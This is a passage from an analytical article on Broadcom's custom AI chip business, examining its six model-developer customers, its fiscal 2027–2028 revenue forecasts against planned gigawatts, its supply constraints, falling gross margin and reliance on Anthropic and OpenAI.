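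There are good reasons to expect more growth. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 a year at the end of September, up from 950 a year earlier, and about 250 spending more than $10 million. It reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means existing customers as a group were spending around nine times as much as a year before. But Kahn points out that these customers can cut back just as freely. By contrast, 70 percent of the $630 billion of contracts Tully counts can't be cancelled.

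On current evidence, Anthropic's income could support leases on a hyperscaler's scale if its growth slows only gradually, but it could not yet support purchases on that scale. OpenAI's income can't support either. OpenAI would need to raise money from investors or lenders to pay for its first gigawatt of Jalapeño. Tan expects such a gigawatt to earn $20 billion a year above its costs, which would cover less than half of OpenAI's current losses.

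## Why Broadcom serves six model developers

If the labs' income doesn't keep up with their plans, Broadcom has few other companies to sell XPUs to. It develops them for six customers and has named four: Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The six plan about 30 gigawatts for fiscal 2027 and 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI account for about 21 of those, so Tan's revenue forecast depends mostly on these two companies.

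### From three customers to six

Broadcom announced a third XPU design at an investor event in March 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom shows a gargantuan AI chip* cites a post by the analyst Patrick Moorhead, who wrote that the design was for a large "consumer AI company". In December, Tan told analysts that each of Broadcom's three customers planned clusters of a million XPUs in 2027. In the transcript in AllMind's *AVGO Q4 2024 Earnings Call*, he estimated that the three would create a market of $60 billion to $90 billion for XPUs and networking in fiscal 2027. CRN's *Hyperscalers’ AI Chip Bets Drive Broadcom Bullet Train To $1 Trillion Valuation* reports that Broadcom also had two potential customers.

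Tan calls a company a prospect until it places production orders, even if Broadcom is already designing a chip for it. The number of customers can therefore rise without Broadcom starting any new work. In 2025, one prospect became the fourth customer by ordering more than $10 billion of racks, according to AllMind's *AVGO Q3 2025 Earnings Call*.

| Date | Customers | Prospects | What Broadcom disclosed |
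|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 3 | – | A design for a "consumer AI company" |
| December 2024 | 3 | 2 | Plans for million-XPU clusters in 2027 |
| September 2025 | 4 | 3 | The $10 billion order |
| March 2026 | 6 | – | OpenAI as the sixth customer |
| June 2026 | 6 | – | $6 billion of orders from the two unnamed customers |

Broadcom had seven customers and prospects in September 2025 but has six customers now. When Edward Snyder of Charter Equity Research mentioned "seven or so" on the June 2026 call, Tan didn't say what had happened to the seventh.

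The order in which Broadcom's customers arrived helps narrow down who the unnamed ones could be. Google has worked with Broadcom on XPUs for ten years and Meta for about three, so both were probably among the first three customers. Anthropic came fourth and OpenAI sixth. That would leave the "consumer AI company" of 2024 and the fifth customer unidentified.

Benzinga's *Broadcom Rocks At AI Event* reports that in March 2024 Arya, the Bank of America analyst, guessed that the consumer company was "potentially ByteDance", the Chinese owner of TikTok. Three months later, Fortune (2024) cited an unnamed person who said Broadcom already supplied an older AI processor for ByteDance's data centres. The two companies were discussing a new chip that would comply with American trade restrictions but had not reached a deal.

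Broadcom has not confirmed that ByteDance is a customer, and one of Tan's later statements is hard to reconcile with the guess that it is. In 2024, Broadcom expected to ship to its new customer within months, and in September 2025 Tan said demand from all three original customers was still growing. But in June 2026 he expected shipments to both unnamed customers to begin late that year. He may have meant a new generation of chip for an old customer. Otherwise, a newer company has replaced one of the original three on the list.

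Tan revealed in December 2025 that the $10 billion order came from Anthropic. Outsiders had wrongly linked it to OpenAI. In its note on the order, the Danish bank Saxo (2025) cited press reports that OpenAI was developing a chip with Broadcom. The reports were correct about the chip, but OpenAI had not placed the order.

The two unnamed customers are small so far. At Tan's price of $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, their $6 billion of orders would amount to 0.2 to 0.3 gigawatts.

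### A rule about the kind of customer

On the September 2026 call, Jim Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked Tan what might hold up his forecast. Tan discussed sites, silicon, substrates and memory, then said that in some ways he was glad to have "only six customers to deal with". He may well have been joking, but he had given Schneider a much firmer answer a year earlier.

In September 2025, Schneider asked whether other companies might be worthy of a custom chip. Tan replied that Broadcom divides the market into the few companies that develop their own large language models and everyone else, whom he calls "enterprise". "We don't address that market," he said of enterprise, because it is hard for Broadcom to serve and Broadcom isn't set up for it. He described himself as "very picky" about who qualifies. A customer has to be investing heavily in leading models and must have, or be building,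 a platform to make money from them. Tan thought he might find one more prospect beyond the seven.

Broadcom serves six model developers because of its policy about the kind of customer it takes. Nothing Tan has said suggests that he would turn away a seventh company that met his conditions. He was still holding to the policy in June 2026, when C.J. Muse of Cantor Fitzgerald asked about smaller, more specialised chip programmes and Tan said he didn't think any of them appealed to him.

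Customers choose their suppliers too, which the word "picky" leaves out. Amazon and Microsoft spend more than enough to qualify, and both have their own accelerators, yet Broadcom has named neither as an XPU customer. SpaceXAI develops its own models and runs the largest known AI data centre, and Broadcom hasn't named it either. Any of the three could be an unnamed customer, but it is at least as likely that some suitable companies preferred another supplier.

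### Tan's reasons

Tan's main argument is that nearly all the demand comes from a few companies. Snyder asked in June whether businesses would soon become a second wave of XPU buyers. According to the MarketBeat transcript, Tan replied that they mostly buy tokens from the companies that make the models, so Broadcom benefits from their growth through those same few customers. Selling directly to a bank would be much harder, because the bank would have to install the chips, build the software that runs on them and write its own applications before it got anything useful. Tan said a few companies may be doing this, but that it was still early.

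This argument is persuasive about banks, but it goes too far if it means hardly anyone else needs accelerators. Any company with enough hardware can run an open-weight model without buying tokens from a frontier developer. In September, Tan said the vast majority of demand for AI computing comes from his small group of customers. That is plausible, because frontier developers need a lot of capacity for training and research as well as for serving customers. Even so, Broadcom has left the rest of the market to suppliers like Nvidia, which can sell a bank the same GPU it sells to everyone else.

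Custom chips need very large orders because each design takes about as much work whether the customer buys ten thousand chips or a million. In September 2025, Tan said Broadcom was developing at least two generations of chips at once for each customer, and it is now developing three each for Meta and OpenAI. Six customers with two or three generations each means 12 to 18 designs at various stages. Broadcom's engineers could perhaps handle more, but every small customer would take experienced people away from designs that might earn tens of billions of dollars.

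Scarce parts are another reason to keep the list short. An XPU needs wafers from TSMC's most advanced production lines, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a substrate (the layered base that connects the finished chip to its circuit board). A shortage of any of these delays the whole chip. The customer also needs ordinary memory for its servers, which Broadcom doesn't necessarily supply. When Timothy Arcuri of UBS suggested in June that competitors could pay for more supply, Tan replied that it was "not just about dropping money", then admitted that money does work.

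By June, Broadcom had secured supply for 2027 and was working on 2028 and 2029. By September, it had enough for its 2028 forecast as well. It is also opening a substrate factory in Singapore in fiscal 2027 to ease what Tan called a key bottleneck. Making commitments this far ahead is easier with a few customers whose plans Broadcom knows well, but if one of them changed its mind, Broadcom would be left with a lot of unused supply.

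The customers have to plan early too, since a chip is useless without a building and power. Broadcom booked more than $30 billion of AI orders in the quarter to early May, almost three times what it shipped. Tan said customers were ordering ahead because they knew how long everything else would take. Broadcom reviews the sites with each customer before it counts on an order, which it could hardly do if it had hundreds of customers instead of six.

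Broadcom also has reason to supply several developers, particularly rivals, because it can't know which will have the best model in 2028. In the third quarter, OpenAI released a strong competitor to Claude and Anthropic's growth slowed. If business moves from one lab to the other, Broadcom can lose an XPU order from the first and gain one from the second. But it would be slow to recover the loss, because a chip designed for OpenAI can't go to Anthropic, and Broadcom's financial guarantees for Anthropic's chips would remain in force. Having six customers also gives little protection if demand falls for all of them at once.

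### Networking for everyone else

Broadcom sells networking chips to many more companies than it builds XPUs with. Kawwas, its semiconductor chief, said in September that nearly all of its XPU customers use Tomahawk 6 switches, as do other companies. The chips follow Ethernet, an open standard, so Broadcom can sell the same switch chip to a company that runs Nvidia's GPUs. Broadcom can be selective about XPUs partly because it still earns money when a company buys someone else's accelerator.

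Networking probably can't make up for a lost XPU customer, though. Networking revenue rose only from about $4.3 billion in the quarter to early May to $4.5 billion in the next quarter, while XPU revenue rose from about $6.5 billion to $12.2 billion. Networking's share of AI revenue fell from almost 40 percent to 27 percent. Tan nevertheless says networking will grow as fast as XPUs over the next few years. In June he was more cautious and expected it to settle at around 30 percent of AI revenue.

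### Google and Meta

Google is Broadcom's oldest XPU customer and, until 2027, its largest. In April 2026, they signed a long-term agreement for Broadcom to develop and supply several generations of TPU. A related agreement on parts for Google's racks runs to 2031. Tan told analysts in September that Broadcom plans to deliver "multi-tens of billions of dollars" of TPUs to Google every year for the next several years.

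In June, Curtis, the Jefferies analyst, asked whether Google had promised a fixed amount or a share of its orders. Tan said Google had committed to a very substantial number of dollars. He did not claim a share, and said he fully expected Google to have "some diversity of sources". The agreement therefore gives Broadcom a minimum level of business but leaves Google free to place orders beyond that with another designer.

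This may also partly explain why Google wasn't buying more from Broadcom if it was short of computing, a question Tan left open in September. Google has MediaTek working on another version of the TPU, so some of Google's growth will go to MediaTek. And some of the TPUs that Broadcom counts under Anthropic may reach Anthropic through Google's cloud.

Broadcom expects to deliver three generations of Meta's accelerator, MTIA, by the end of 2027 and to deploy 3 gigawatts through 2028. Meta has ordered the first gigawatt, including networking, for delivery from the second half of 2027. At Tan's price, the full 3 gigawatts would be worth $60 billion to $90 billion. He expects Anthropic to deploy five times that capacity in the same two years.

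### Thirty gigawatts and $345 billion

Tan forecasts $115 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028. On the September call, Rasgon added up the customers' plans, and Tan accepted his total of 30 gigawatts.

| Customer | Fiscal 2027 (GW) | Fiscal 2028 (GW) | Both years (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| OpenAI | 1.3 | over 5 | over 6.3 |
| Meta | – | – | about 3 |
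| Google and the two unnamed customers | – | – | about 5.7 |
| All six | about 10 | about 20 | about 30 |

The last row comes from Rasgon, and the figure for Google and the unnamed customers is what remains after subtracting the others. That remainder would be worth $114 billion to $171 billion at Tan's price, which is enough to cover Google's tens of billions a year. The gigawatt figures are consistent with one another but hard to reconcile with the revenue forecast.

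For 30 gigawatts, $345 billion works out to $11.5 billion per gigawatt, well below Tan's $20 billion to $30 billion. He explained that some of the buildings won't be ready in time, so "somewhat less" than 30 gigawatts will go into production by the end of fiscal 2028.

| Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt | Gigawatts that $345 billion covers | Share of the 30 planned |
|---|---|---|
| $11.5 billion (Rasgon's calculation) | 30 | 100% |
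| $15 billion | 23 | 77% |
| $20 billion (bottom of Tan's range) | 17 | 58% |
| $30 billion (top of Tan's range) | 11.5 | 38% |

At Tan's price, the forecast covers between two fifths and three fifths of the plans, so "somewhat less" understates the gap. The true share would be lower, because the $345 billion also includes networking chips for companies that don't buy XPUs. If those chips made up a tenth of the total, the rest would pay for only 10 to 16 gigawatts.

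Anthropic and OpenAI plan 6.3 gigawatts for fiscal 2027, which would cost them at least $126 billion. That alone exceeds Broadcom's entire forecast for the year, before counting purchases by Google, Meta or anyone else. If Google spends $30 billion and all other customers, including those buying networking equipment, spend $15 billion, the forecast leaves $70 billion from the two labs, enough for 2.3 to 3.5 gigawatts. These assumptions are rough, but the result is much closer to the 3.5 gigawatts in Broadcom's April filing on Anthropic than to the 5 gigawatts Tan describes.

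Construction delays could explain a gap this large, because many of the sites for 2028 don't exist yet. But if delays explain all of it, Tan expects around half of his customers' plans, or more, to slip past October 2028. He didn't say that, and his statements about individual customers suggest otherwise. He said that OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts were on track and that he had "clear line of sight" to Anthropic's 10 gigawatts.

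Part of the gap might come from mixing up calendar years and fiscal years. Tan and Rasgon agreed in June that more of the 2027 shipments would come in the second half of the year, and Broadcom's fiscal year ends two months before the calendar year does. But even if a third of the gigawatts for 2028 arrived in November and December, about 23 gigawatts would still fall within the two fiscal years, worth $467 billion at the bottom of Tan's range.

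A lower price would do more to close the gap. At $15 billion per gigawatt, the bottom of the range that Buchalter recalled Tan using in the past, the forecast covers 23 gigawatts, which one could fairly call somewhat less than 30. Broadcom might well earn less per gigawatt in future if it sells only chips, because its first orders from Anthropic were for whole racks that included other companies' parts. But those orders came to $21 billion for roughly a gigawatt, and Tan says that the price is now higher, not lower. (He was not consistent about the trend. In June he told one analyst that revenue per gigawatt was "relatively stable" and another that it would increase.)

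Supply may also be a limit. In his prepared remarks, Tan said that demand for 2027 exceeded the forecast and that Broadcom would work to improve supply, which implies that $115 billion is about what Broadcom can get made. When Rasgon asked, Tan mentioned only the buildings. Both could be limits, since a customer with an unfinished building doesn't need the chips yet. Investors would care which one matters more, because Broadcom can earn more by finding more substrates and memory if chips are the bottleneck, but it can do much less about unfinished buildings.

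Tan's explanation is therefore right about the direction of the gap, but it explains the size only if delays are very long or the price is lower. The revenue forecast is more reliable than the gigawatt figures because Broadcom has matched it to supply it has secured and sites it has examined, whereas the gigawatts describe what customers want. It would be a mistake to multiply Tan's gigawatts by his price per gigawatt, because that gives $600 billion to $900 billion, which he has not forecast.

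### Can Broadcom reach the forecast?

Tan's past forecasts have been too low. In mid-2025, he suggested Broadcom's AI revenue would grow by 50 to 60 percent in fiscal 2026, to no more than about $32 billion. He raised that forecast after the Anthropic order, and Broadcom now expects $58 billion. In 2024, he estimated that three customers would spend $60 billion to $90 billion with all suppliers in fiscal 2027. He now expects Broadcom alone to receive $115 billion from six customers that year. He joked in September that analysts always come back with a bigger number than the one he gives them, and said he tries to be conservative.

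Broadcom expects $21.7 billion of AI revenue in the last quarter of fiscal 2026. From there, growth of about 12 percent a quarter would be enough to reach $115 billion in fiscal 2027. AI revenue grew 54 percent in the latest reported quarter, and Broadcom expects 30 percent growth in the next, so growth could slow a lot and still meet the forecast. Reaching $230 billion in fiscal 2028 would then require growth to speed up again to about 23 percent a quarter, with quarterly revenue already above $30 billion. If growth came late in 2027, the 2028 figure would be easier to reach because Broadcom would start 2028 from a higher level.

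The fiscal 2027 forecast therefore looks safe unless something goes badly wrong with Anthropic or the supply chain. The fiscal 2028 forecast depends on orders that aren't yet under contract, lenders who haven't agreed to finance them, and sites where work hasn't begun.

### Relying on two buyers

Futurum Research's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* (2026) notes that AI demand is changing Broadcom's customer concentration. By a rough calculation, if AI revenue follows the planned gigawatts and Broadcom's other businesses stay at their current $52 billion a year, Anthropic and OpenAI would provide about $72 billion of revenue in fiscal 2027, or 43 percent of the company's total. In fiscal 2028 they would provide about $173 billion, or 61 percent. These shares would be lower if delays affected the labs more than Google and Meta, which already run their own data centres.

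If the labs then took only half of what they planned in fiscal 2028, Broadcom's AI revenue would be about $144 billion. That would still be a quarter more than in fiscal 2027, so slower growth would not endanger the company, but it would upset investors who had counted on $230 billion. Broadcom would also have bought parts for chips that nobody had ordered.

Broadcom could reuse some labs' parts more easily than others'. Google could take some of the TPUs that Anthropic no longer wanted, but Jalapeño has no comparable second buyer. Broadcom could redirect wafers and memory that it hadn't yet turned into Jalapeños, but it couldn't resell the finished chips.

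Tan replies that the demand is real and that the other four customers can pay for themselves. He expects Anthropic's credit to improve now that its shares are listed, but admitted that he had "less clarity" about OpenAI. His reply is fair but limited, because the other four customers account for less than a third of the planned gigawatts.

### Customers who could design without Broadcom

In September 2025, Tan said his XPU customers were on a journey "towards compute self-sufficiency", by which he meant relying less on Nvidia. But a company that learns to design more of its own chip may also need less from Broadcom. Broadcom's three largest customers have all taken steps in that direction. Google has brought in MediaTek, OpenAI has built a design team that did much of the work on Jalapeño, and Anthropic has hired the founder of Google's TPU programme and plans to work with Samsung.

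MediaTek is the most immediate threat, since it already has a TPU in development. Tan pointed out in September that Broadcom was shipping its 8i before MediaTek's 8t, even though work on the 8t began earlier. That is a good argument for Broadcom if the two projects were equally hard and Google wanted them at the same time. Tan gave no evidence for either condition, and MediaTek might explain the order differently. Even a late 8t would help Google negotiate the price of the next generation.

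Tan argues that Broadcom's design blocks and its record of getting chips into production at the first attempt are hard to copy. These advantages protect Broadcom most while computing is scarce. Once computing is more plentiful and a few months' delay matters less, customers will have more reason to try other chip designers.

Customers also can't leave quickly. Broadcom is working on OpenAI's second and third generations of chips and is committed to several more generations with Google, so both relationships should last until close to the end of the decade. Departures therefore pose little risk to the forecast through fiscal 2028. A customer that wanted to leave would probably do so one generation at a time, as Google has, and Broadcom would first see smaller orders and lower prices.

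Broadcom could keep some of a customer's business even if the customer moved to an accelerator from MediaTek or Samsung. The new chip would still need a network, and Tan says that all of Broadcom's XPUs use Ethernet, so the customer could keep its Broadcom switches. But Ethernet is an open standard, and Tan has said that customers like it partly because they can buy the switches from other companies.

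### Falling gross margin

Broadcom's gross margin, the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of what it sells, fell from 78.4 percent in the third quarter of fiscal 2025 to 75 percent a year later. The company expects 73 percent in the fourth quarter. XPUs have lower margins than its software and networking products, and they contain a growing amount of expensive memory that Broadcom has to buy.

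Most of the fall in overall gross margin that year came from chip revenue growing faster than software revenue. Software, which has a gross margin of about 94 percent, dropped from 43 to 30 percent of revenue. The semiconductor margin was about 67 percent at both the start and the end of the year, which supports Broadcom's claim that its chips have not become structurally less profitable. But that margin fell from about 70 percent to about 67 percent in the last three months of that period, as XPU sales took off.

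Tan told analysts in September to focus on operating margin instead of gross margin. Operating margin also subtracts research, sales and administrative costs. It rose to 67.9 percent from about 65.5 percent a year earlier because revenue grew far faster than those costs.

That can't continue for long. Research, sales and administration now take only about 7 percent of revenue, so even cutting them to nothing would add only about 7 points to operating margin, and any larger fall in gross margin would reduce it. In Broadcom's guidance, both margins already fall by about two points between the third and fourth quarters.

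Suppose AI revenue reaches $230 billion in fiscal 2028 and the other businesses don't grow. Software would make up about an eighth of revenue, and with the semiconductor margin still at 67 percent, gross margin would be about 70 percent. If the semiconductor margin fell to 60 percent, gross margin would be about 64 percent. Tan expects earnings of more than $30 a share that year. At the current share count, tax rate and interest costs, that would require an operating margin of about 63 percent. Broadcom could comfortably reach that margin in the first case but almost certainly not in the second, even if it met the revenue forecast.

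Broadcom would earn far more in total than it does today even at lower margins, so lower margins aren't a reason to refuse the business. But they leave less room for mistakes, and part of the profit on each sale to the labs has to compensate Broadcom for the guarantees behind that sale.

### The December results

Investors seem to accept only part of the forecast. Broadcom's shares fell in late trading on 2 September, which SiliconANGLE attributes to fourth-quarter guidance below Wall Street's expectations. By the start of December they were at $327.08, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Shares Close at $327.08 Ahead of Dec. 9 Results* (2026). That is about 11 times the $30 a share that Tan expects for fiscal 2028, which is a low price if Broadcom is going to double its AI revenue twice. Investors may doubt that the labs will buy so much, or they may expect sales to fall afterwards.

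Broadcom reports its fourth quarter on 9 December 2026. The results will show whether AI revenue reached $21.7 billion, but most of the fiscal 2028 forecast will remain untested, and Broadcom has said it won't update its two-year AI guidance every quarter. The forecast for the next quarter should be more informative. If AI revenue were growing steadily towards a total of $115 billion in fiscal 2027, it would be a little over $24 billion that quarter. A much lower forecast would mean Broadcom was relying on a large jump late in the year, when Anthropic's new sites and most of OpenAI's first Jalapeños are due.
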